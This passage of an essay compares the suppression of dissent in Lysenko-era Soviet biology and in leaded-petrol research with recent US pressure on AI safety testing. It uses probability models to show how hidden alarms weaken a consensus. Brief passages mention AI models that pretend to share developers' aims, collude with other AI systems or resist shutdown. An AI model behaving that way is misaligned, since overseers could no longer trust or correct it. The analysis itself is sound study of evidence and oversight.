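Even so, Khrushchev reversed some of these gains. In December 1958 *Pravda* attacked *Botanicheskii zhurnal* for its campaign against Lysenko, and Sukachev and his fellow editors lost control of the journal. Nikolai Dubinin, the first director of the Novosibirsk institute, lost his post soon afterwards under pressure from Khrushchev. Lysenko became president of VASKhNIL again in 1961, eight years after biologists abroad learned the structure of DNA.

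### The Nuzhdin vote and the loss of the patron

In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences considered promoting Nikolai Nuzhdin to full membership. Nuzhdin had long worked under Lysenko at the Institute of Genetics and had defended Michurinist biology in the British journal *Nature*. His election would have strengthened Lysenko's side in the Academy. The biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt and the physicists Tamm and Andrei Sakharov spoke against him at the general assembly. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, held Nuzhdin and Lysenko responsible for the "shameful backwardness of Soviet biology". The members rejected Nuzhdin by secret ballot.

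The secret ballot protected the members who voted, because officials could not trace their votes. The speakers could be identified, but Sakharov and Tamm had some protection because dismissing them would have hurt the weapons program. Their intervention is better evidence than the Kurchatov story that nuclear work protected physicists, because the speeches and the vote certainly took place.

The vote infuriated Khrushchev. According to a document Pollock cites, he threatened on 11 July to disband the Academy. He might have carried it out, but the Central Committee removed him from power in October. Pollock writes that the party fully rejected Lysenko's promises only after Khrushchev's removal. In 1965 Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics, which he had held since Vavilov's arrest.

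Foreign genetics, the discovery of the double helix and opposition from physicists had weakened Lysenko's doctrine before 1964. They led many scientists to oppose him and made his claims look absurd even to people outside biology. But Khrushchev's support kept him in place, and he was removed only after Khrushchev's fall, within months.

Lysenko had also lost a patron in 1953, when Stalin died, but he found another in Khrushchev. Finding a third was much harder by 1964, because a new leader who supported him would have had to quarrel with the Academy and explain away decades of foreign research. The poor harvest of 1963, after which the Soviet Union bought grain abroad, also made new promises about crops less attractive. Scientific opposition probably contributed to Lysenko's final defeat mainly by making Khrushchev's successors unlikely to want him.

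In 1965, inspectors sent by the Academy exposed the falling milk yields at Lysenko's experimental farm. The farm had been collecting the evidence for about a decade. Checking it required little more than arithmetic and permission to see the farm's records, but Lysenko's political protection had made that permission hard to get.

Lysenko's monopoly ended without a full reckoning. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Borinskaya and colleagues report that an unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and that the authorities either prosecuted people who investigated the affair or drove them out of the country. *Pravda* finally printed the Letter of Three Hundred, with some cuts, in January 1989.

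## What agreement among scientists shows when dissent is punished

When many scientists agree, people outside the field usually take it as evidence that they are right. That inference was unreliable in Soviet biology after August 1948, when many scientists only pretended to agree with Lysenko. A simple probability model can show how much evidence a consensus provides when dissenters risk punishment.

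### The value of a reassuring report

Suppose a researcher tests an AI system that is either safe or unsafe. The test raises an alarm with probability r if the system is unsafe and with a lower probability q if it is safe. A researcher who sees an alarm may be afraid to report it, and with probability s reports a reassuring result instead.

A reassuring report can therefore mean that the test raised no alarm or that the researcher hid one. If the system is safe, the probability of such a report is (1 − q) + qs, which equals 1 − q(1 − s). If the system is unsafe, it is 1 − r(1 − s). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the system is safe:

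likelihood ratio = (1 − q(1 − s)) / (1 − r(1 − s))

To update on the report, a reader multiplies the odds of safety by this ratio. For example, a ratio of 4.5 changes even odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%.

The table uses r = 0.8 and q = 0.1. These values are illustrative and do not describe any real test.

| Share of alarms that researchers hide (s) | Likelihood ratio of one reassurance | Effect of ten reassurances on the odds of safety | Chance that an unsafe system gets ten reassurances out of ten |
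| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | × 3.4 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | × 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | × 2.1 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | no change | 100% |

If everyone reports honestly, ten independent reassurances are very strong evidence of safety. Replication is useful for the same reason, and *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that it makes a finding more likely to be true. But if researchers hide 90% of alarms, ten reassurances are weaker evidence than one from a researcher who reports honestly.

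Pressure also makes unanimity more common. If scientists reported every result, ten tests of a safe system would all clear it only 35% of the time, because the test sometimes raises false alarms. If they hid 90% of alarms, this would rise to 90%.

Better tests hardly help, because even a perfect test, with r = 1 and q = 0, gives a ratio of 1/s, which is only 1.11 when s is 0.9. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis 2005) uses the same algebra for medical research. Its bias term is the share of analyses that researchers report as findings even though they should not have produced one. In his 2007 reply to critics, Ioannidis derived a similar limit on how credible a finding can become as errors in the study shrink.

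Those critics, Goodman and Greenland (2007), found his argument partly circular. They pointed out that his bias term drastically weakens every study, even analyses that combine many trials, so his pessimistic conclusion follows largely from that assumption. The same objection applies here, because setting s at 0.9 assumes that the consensus is nearly worthless. To find out whether a real field is in that state, we need evidence from outside the model, such as dismissals, private letters or a secret ballot like the Soviet Academy's vote on Nuzhdin.

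### The value of a single alarm

An unsafe system leads to a reported alarm with probability r(1 − s), and a safe one with probability q(1 − s). Dividing the second by the first cancels the factor 1 − s, so a reported alarm has a likelihood ratio for safety of q/r, or 1/8. Pressure therefore makes reported alarms rarer without making each one weaker evidence that the system is unsafe.

Suppose nine researchers report reassuring results about a system's safety and one reports an alarming result. If researchers report honestly, a reader who started at even odds should be almost certain that the system is safe, at about 95,000 to 1. If they hide 90% of alarming results, the same nine-to-one split should lead that reader to put the probability of safety at about 19%.

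This result depends on nobody inventing alarms. Suppose that 5% of researchers whose test raised no alarm report one anyway, perhaps to get attention or to help a competitor. In an honest field this would matter little. In the field where researchers hide 90% of real alarms, invented ones would make up a large share of the alarms readers see, and the probability of safety after the same ten reports would be about 46% rather than 19%. A lone dissenter in a repressed field deserves a careful hearing, but readers still need to check the evidence.

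### Missing reports

Researchers may also keep an alarm to themselves without claiming that the system passed. Every reassurance that readers see is then honest and has the full ratio of 4.5, but the danger is that readers don't see the withheld alarms.

Suppose ten researchers test an unsafe system. On average, eight get an alarming result. If all eight stay silent, readers see only two reassuring results, and the evidence seems to favour safety by about 20 to 1. But a reader who knows that ten people ran the test can also count the eight silences. If researchers stay silent only when they get an alarming result, each silence is as strong a sign of danger as a published alarm, which is 1/8 as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Together, the two reassuring results and eight silences favour the conclusion that the system is unsafe by more than 800,000 to 1.

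Real researchers stay silent for many other reasons, such as running out of money, so a missing report is usually weaker evidence than this. A public list of planned tests would still help readers a great deal, even if it could not force anyone to publish.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence for a claim can also make a fully rational reader less confident in it when stronger evidence would have been easy to get, even if selective reporting is the only bias. If the claim were true, someone would probably have published a stronger result by now. For example, a developer that publishes only an easy safety test when it could easily have run a demanding one may give readers reason to worry.

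### Readers who do not know how strong the pressure is

So far, the reader has known the value of s. Outsiders rarely do, and for them a growing consensus can become less convincing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a field is honest and a 10% chance that it is under total pressure, so that every scientist reports that a system is safe whatever the test shows. The first three reports of safety multiply the odds that the system is safe by about 7. Further agreement lowers that multiplier, to about 4 after ten reports and 2 after twenty, because even a safe system should occasionally set off a false alarm, and a long run without one begins to suggest suppression.

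*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same effect in police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. The paper connects this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court had to acquit a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime.

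By the same logic, a dissenter can sometimes make the majority more believable. If pressure would have hidden every alarm, and the reader above sees nine reassurances and one alarm, then the field was not under pressure, and the odds of safety rise from 4 to 1 to about 95,000 to 1. But if pressure would have hidden only 90% of alarms, the odds are between 9 and 10 to 1 with or without the dissenter.

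The formula assumes that researchers are equally likely to hide an alarm whether the system is safe or unsafe, and a patron could exploit this assumption by tolerating harmless criticism. Ioannidis makes the same assumption about his bias term, because researchers typically cannot know which relationships are real. But a patron with inside knowledge might press harder when there is something to hide. Suppose researchers hide 95% of alarms about unsafe systems but only half of the false alarms about safe ones. The public then hears an alarm from 4% of tests on unsafe systems and 5% of tests on safe ones, so an alarm is slight evidence of safety.

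### How a funder can bias a field of honest researchers

A funder can also distort a consensus without frightening anyone. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe "industrial selection", in which a funder looks for scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results and pays them to do more of the same work.

Some cardiologists thought drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives, because irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned in 1979 that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took only days or weeks. Drug companies mainly funded researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle later found potentially deadly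 side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he took industry money, but the money helped make his method standard.

Researchers eventually counted deaths in a large trial. According to Wiki Journal Club, 8.3% of patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo, although the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that such drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

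To check whether funding alone could produce this outcome, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists who never lie and whose beliefs don't depend on money. The scientists choose whether to give a drug. Withholding it works 50% of the time, while giving it works 45% of the time.

1. Each scientist gets a method that makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is. These errors are random and average zero.
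2. In each round, scientists run 50 to 100 trials of the option they currently prefer, and update their beliefs on their own results and those of their contacts.
3. The company looks for methods that make the drug seem at least three percentage points better than it is, and pays for extra trials by the scientists who use them.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The replacement learns a method from someone in the community, most likely from a scientist who runs many trials.

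Company money therefore first adds favourable data and then increases the number of scientists trained in the favourable method. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. The company had no such influence if everyone used the same method, because it then had no methods to choose between.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their model. When it supported the most productive scientists, it made the bias worse, because the company's money had already made its favoured scientists more productive. The public funder reduced the bias only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

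One weakness is that the company knows from the start how each scientist's method will perform. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto 2023) removes this advantage. Its industry funder has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce the results it wants, and it still disrupts the consensus. Adding a second funder that chooses scientists at random partly counteracts the effect. However, both funders can support as many scientists as they like, which is a generous assumption even for a rich company.

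Scientists in both models cannot argue about whose method is better. The cardiologists did argue, and some industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. So the simulations probably overstate how long such a bias lasts, at least where someone can eventually count deaths. But they may understate it in a field with little funding from outside industry, as with leaded petrol, where industry paid for much of the safety research.

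### Selective sharing

A company can also leave scientists alone and influence what everyone else hears about their work. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this selective sharing. Their example is the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

Their simulation adds policy makers, who hear from some of the scientists, and a propagandist, who shows the policy makers only the studies that happen to point the wrong way. The studies are all genuine. In many runs, the scientists settled on the better option while the policy makers became nearly certain that the worse one was better.

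The propagandist relies on honest studies that mislead by chance, which are more common when studies are small. If a treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will find that it works less than half the time. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand will. Adding scientists did not reliably help policy makers who still listened to only a few of them, because it also gave the propagandist more misleading results to share.

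A company that runs its own studies can also publish selectively by splitting them into many small ones. Weatherall and colleagues give the extreme example of 1,000 studies with a single observation each, from which the company publishes only the failures. An AI developer with cheap automated tests could similarly publish only the favourable results from a large set.

The policy makers in this model naively treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew how the company chose those studies would discount them, just as a reader can count missing reports. Weatherall and colleagues suggest such discounting as a possible defence, along with consulting more scientists and funding fewer, larger studies.

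### The cost of a single approved method

Even if researchers are honest and publish everything, ten reassurances give a combined ratio of 3.4 million only if the tests are independent. If all ten researchers run the same test, they share its blind spot, so the last nine results may add nothing, which would leave the ratio at 4.5. An official doctrine can easily cause this if it prescribes how to investigate a question as well as what to conclude.

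Suppose three safety checks each miss 20% of faults. If they fail independently, a fault gets past all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always miss the same faults, 20% get past, and the second and third checks catch nothing the first one missed. If all three checks miss the same 5% of faults and their other misses are independent, about 5.4% get through, nearly seven times as many as with full independence.

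*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies this reasoning to methods for aligning AI systems. It checks seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all of their weaknesses. In the most familiar, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. The second uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.

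Techniques with different weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable systems. A developer that chose by cost alone would therefore end up with safeguards that fail under the same conditions, even if nobody had declared them the only acceptable ones. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, even over some that are more reliable on their own.

Their ratings are tentative judgements and not always consistent. They warn in the text that one technique, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and to collusion between AI systems, but their table lists it as prone to neither. They also leave out safety evaluations, so their results do not show how often real tests of AI systems miss the same faults.

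A patron who approves only one method could just as easily choose one with a blind spot as an accurate one, and then nobody would be using a different method that might reveal the problem. Holman and Bruner's simulation leaves out this risk. In it, a community with only one method always has an accurate one, because removing the variety also removes the errors. So although industrial selection needs a variety of methods to choose from, that isn't enough to justify approving only one.

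## Leaded petrol: a safety question controlled by one industry

From 1926 to 1965, American experts generally agreed that lead harmed people only at high doses and that the lead in city air was harmless. *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (Needleman, 2000) reports that most of the data on lead poisoning came from the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati. Companies that made and sold leaded petrol funded the laboratory. For about 40 years, these companies largely decided what was accepted as knowledge about their product's safety, even though they had no power to arrest or imprison anyone who disagreed.

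In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, in which part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment and wastes power. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The next year General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it under a label that did not mention lead.

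### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey. Thirty-five of the other 44 workers became seriously ill, with tremors and hallucinations. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) takes these figures from newspapers of the time. Men had also died at a DuPont plant and a General Motors plant. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the total at 13 to 15 known deaths, while the figures in *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol.

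The companies already had a safety study under way. General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. Under the first agreement, in September 1923, the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to send manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them as well, and got it. (Anthropic had a similar right over METR's review of its August risk report.)

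The Bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth man died, and called the danger to the public remote. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, and other scientists criticised the study. The Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up the way it would in a busy street.

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. Ethyl suspended sales that month. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly all petrol would contain lead before the public noticed. He and Hamilton wanted to keep lead out of petrol, but Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health professionals thought it unfair to ban the additive without definite proof of harm.

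The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and it urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. That research never took place. The Public Health Service instead accepted advice that the industry should pay for any further studies, and sales resumed in 1926.

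Even this publicly funded committee had depended on company data. An Ethyl test suggested that 70% of the lead in petrol stayed inside the engine. Using such figures, one member estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. By the 1960s city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least 50 times the estimate, though there was far more traffic by then.

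### Kehoe's burden-of-proof rule

The advice to let the industry pay came from Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate its plants. At the conference he promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Henderson wanted the makers to have to prove the additive harmless before selling it instead.

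There is some sense in Kehoe's rule, because no company can prove that a substance will never harm anyone. Cole, a defender of leaded petrol, was still making this point in 1975. Waiting for evidence of harm can be reasonable if the harm appears quickly and people who don't depend on the manufacturer are looking for it, but neither condition held for low doses of lead.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, uses Alan Loeb's work to explain why the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, the proof would take many years, during which Ethyl would make money and the public would bear the risk. The promise to stop was also legally unenforceable. Between 1926 and 1985, American drivers burned more than 6 million tons of lead.

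The rule protected leaded petrol even better because the product's defenders also held most of the data. Kehoe directed the Kettering Laboratory while also serving as a professor at the University of Cincinnati and as Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary, equipped his laboratory and funded most of his research. In a letter to the university's president, he called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject".

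To meet Kehoe's standard of proof, a critic therefore needed measurements that hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to make. If an outsider produced a worrying result, the industry's scientists could point to remaining uncertainty and ask for more research. This control went further than industrial selection, since the companies had little need to search among many scientists for a favourable method.

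Some experts were less confident in private than in public. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied leaded petrol for Ethyl, told a government official in 1925 that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, vouched for the product's safety in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Readers did not know that he was also a consultant to Ethyl. As in Soviet biology, experts looked more united in print than they were.

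### How Kehoe mistook exposure for nature

Kehoe's main scientific claim was that lead is a natural part of the human body. He believed that people eliminate about as much lead as they take in, and that lead does no harm below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood.

Kehoe based the claim on people he thought had little exposure. At the Dayton plant, he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did not, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Needleman writes that Kehoe measured the lead in the dishes and dismissed it.

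Suppose plant workers who handle a lead compound carry 30 units of lead, colleagues who don't handle it carry 20, and someone with no industrial exposure would carry less than 1. A researcher who treats 20 units as the natural level will attribute only 10 to the product. He will also conclude that 20 must be safe, because everyone has it.

Contamination in the laboratory made the mistake harder to see. If dust and impure chemicals add 10 units to every sample, then samples containing 1 unit and 10 units will measure as 11 and 20, so a tenfold difference looks less than twofold.

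Kehoe's finding that the body reaches a balance did not show that exposure to lead was safe. A person can eliminate as much lead as they take in while carrying a harmful amount, just as a bath with the tap running and the plug out can hold a steady level whether it is almost empty or almost full.

Kehoe had a partial excuse. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that the ability to measure small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But a second laboratory with different funding might have questioned his choice of comparison groups, since doing so required no new instruments.

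### Patterson's clean laboratory

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was measuring the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium produces as it decays. He kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory predicted, because it was also getting in from the air, the water, his chemicals and even his hair. To keep it out, he filtered the laboratory's air, purified its water and chemicals, and had his staff work in gowns and masks.

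These precautions let Patterson measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could, and he realised that the contamination extended far beyond his laboratory. In September 1965 he published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* in a medical journal, the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally, and argued that the levels Kehoe had called "normal" were only typical. He also tested samples that modern industry had not contaminated: old Greenland ice, tuna from deep water and mummies from before the Iron Age.

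Patterson estimated the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air with 1 microgram per cubic metre had 2,000 times that amount, but only about a hundredth of the level Kehoe had estimated to be safe, which was about 100 micrograms.

Patterson's measurements removed the main reason for believing that ordinary exposure to lead was safe, although a 2,000-fold increase does not by itself prove that anyone is ill. He argued that the harm grows gradually with the dose and that doctors were missing its milder forms, but in 1965 he had little direct medical evidence for this.

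The journal sent the article to Kehoe for review. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publication, so that readers could see how wrong Patterson was. Soviet geneticists had no such chance to publish after August 1948, when their opponents controlled the biology journals.

Patterson still faced pressure over his views. Representatives of Ethyl visited him and, in his words, tried to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture predicting that science would shut their business down. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed. Needleman's source is a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992. The timing suggests a link, but funders end contracts for many reasons, and a letter from the injured party almost 30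 years later is not enough to establish theirs. Patterson kept his post and found other funding.

Patterson also lost influence over official advice. When the National Academy of Sciences assembled a panel on airborne lead in the early 1970s, it left out him and two other prominent scientists who were worried about lead. It appointed consultants from DuPont, Ethyl and the Kettering Laboratory, and a DuPont scientist drafted the section on lead additives. The panel's 1972 report found no evidence of harm at low levels, and the industry publicised it as evidence that airborne lead was safe. Patterson later served on the Academy's next lead committee, whose 1980 report includes a chapter of his dissent.

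### The removal of lead from petrol

In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee led by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or traffic policemen were breathing in more lead than in 1937, and cited falling lead levels in Cincinnati's air. But the earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, which could explain the fall. Patterson pointed to figures from a national sampling network that showed lead in the same city rising, so the senators could now compare Kehoe's data with another source.

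The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate fuel. In December 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe drafting this rule as junior employees. They thought Patterson was probably right but did not rely on his work, because they could not link his findings to particular amounts of lead in petrol. They also feared that the rule would be overturned if he was successfully attacked in court. They relied instead on a wider range of studies, including research on lead in street dust and children's blood.

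The industry's defenders replied that petrol would become more expensive and that as many as 50 refineries might close. According to Bridbord and Hanson, one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the lead rules. In 1925 the companies had claimed that nothing else could replace tetraethyl lead, but Kovarik cites internal memos in which they discussed alcohol and benzene as alternatives.

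The industry's best argument was that old paint, rather than petrol, caused most of the severe lead poisoning in children. Many public health scientists agreed and worried that a campaign against leaded petrol would take money from work on paint. The health secretary, Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. So the industry's view had sincere supporters in government, even if much of the research they knew came from the industry.

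A court panel struck down the EPA's rule in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976. The judges held that the EPA could take precautions without proof of actual harm, and so rejected Kehoe's rule as a legal standard. American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by 1986, and Congress's ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

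The average American child's blood contained 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1978 and 3.6 by the mid-1990s. Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the fall to the declining use of leaded petrol, because blood lead fell as that use fell, both in the United States and in other countries. Less lead in food and paint also contributed.

Researchers could then look for harm at lead levels they had been unable to study before. In the early 1970s almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had hardly any children with low levels to compare with the rest. As companies kept selling leaded petrol to everyone, they had made it increasingly hard to produce the proof that Kehoe demanded.

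### The industry and the Soviet state compared

| | Lysenko's biology | The safety of leaded petrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of power | The party controlled posts, journals and teaching | Companies funded most of the research and held the data |
| Penalty for dissent | Dismissal and expulsion from the party, after years in which the state had shot or imprisoned scientists | Lost contracts, exclusion from committees and attacks on reputation |
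| Duration | 16 years as official doctrine | About 40 years as the expert consensus |
| What ended it | Khrushchev's fall, after long opposition from scientists | Independent measurements, a new regulator and a change in car technology |

The companies had far less power than Stalin, yet their view lasted longer. This is weak evidence that money controls a science better than terror does, since the damage from low doses of lead was hard to detect and Lysenko had official support for 17 years before 1948. The size of the two fields probably mattered too, because the Soviet state had to silence an established science with its own institutes, textbooks and students, while the lead industry only had to pay for most of the work in a small specialty that few others wanted to fund.

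The milder penalties left critics of leaded petrol able to find support elsewhere. Patterson lost two funders and carried on with others, whereas a geneticist dismissed by the Soviet state, which employed nearly every biologist, could not simply move to a rival institution. But attacks on reputation could discourage scientists with less secure jobs. Needleman, whose study of children's teeth had linked lead to worse performance at school, faced a misconduct inquiry in 1991. Kovarik reports that the idea for it came from a law firm representing Ethyl. The inquiry vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions, but he asked how such treatment would affect junior scientists thinking of studying a commercial product.

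In both cases the doctrine lost an important backer before it collapsed. General Motors, which had invented leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. It later chose to meet new pollution limits with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead, so it needed unleaded petrol. The converters would eventually have removed most lead from American roads even without a health rule, but only as drivers replaced their old cars. Ethyl still sold the lead additive, and it fought the health rule in court until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

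## How a government could impose a view of AI safety

A government can choose which scientists to pay, as the companies that sold leaded petrol could. It can also appoint the heads of public laboratories, keep those laboratories' results secret and refuse to buy from companies whose products it dislikes. The United States has used several of these powers on AI safety science since early 2025.

Most of these measures have changed which questions researchers study, whereas in 1948 the Soviet state penalised scientists for their conclusions. The two can look the same to someone who has lost a laboratory, but one test is whether that person would have kept it after reaching the opposite conclusion. A government that closes a laboratory to save money will close it whatever the staff found, while Schmalhausen would probably have kept his institute if he had agreed with Lysenko.

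### Official statements

A leader's opinion has no legal force by itself, but officials and funders can infer from it what will please him. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also told AI critics to "BEWARE!", Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Axios, 2026).

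Trump's guardrail remark was about who should control AI. The same day, he made a claim about the danger itself, calling fears of "AI taking over the World" a "HOAX". The fullest quotation is in Corky (2026), *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, a post on a link-sharing site. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* also reports the word "HOAX". Researchers can test parts of Trump's claim, for example by checking whether models resist being shut down, so it is closer to Stalin's letter to Lysenko than the guardrail remark is.

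Soviet ministries began dismissing biologists within weeks of learning Stalin's view, but nobody is publicly known to have lost a post for disputing Trump's view. The heads of rival AI companies also kept calling for caution.

His government had also acted as though some models were dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Someone can worry about hacking and still dismiss the risk of an AI takeover, but an official trying to guess the approved view of AI risk would have received mixed signals.

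Two weeks later Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and not to acknowledge the older term. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies only to the executive branch and does not change old documents.

The main harm to science is probably confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. The order applies the term to anything that already counts as AI under US law, which arguably includes a spam filter. A federal report that "SI" is safe could therefore be very weak evidence about the systems that worry safety researchers.

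### The public testing institutes

A public institute can test a model before release, often with access that outside scientists lack. The government sets the institute's mandate and budget, appoints its head and decides whether it may publish.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's work, but research on misalignment, the main concern of AI safety science, continued. That July the institute announced an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

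In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate stressed national security and the assessment of foreign models, and that autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI also kept people who knew the alignment problem well. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

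The administration interfered much more in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent body became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

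In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said the halt would apply while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had just signed, and that CAISI was still testing models internally. In November CAISI still had no permanent head and was still not publishing, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials who described this wanted to remain anonymous because they feared repercussions for current staff.

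The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to need special handling, and developers may volunteer them for up to 30 days of government access before sharing them with other trusted partners. One legitimate reason for this secrecy is that a detailed public report on how a model breaks into a bank could help criminals. However, outside scientists cannot repeat a classified test or find its mistakes.

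A complete halt also misleads readers less than a partial one. Readers learn nothing from CAISI's silence if it withholds every assessment, but if it published only the reassuring ones, they would be like the policy makers in the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, who saw genuine studies that someone had selected. Some critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

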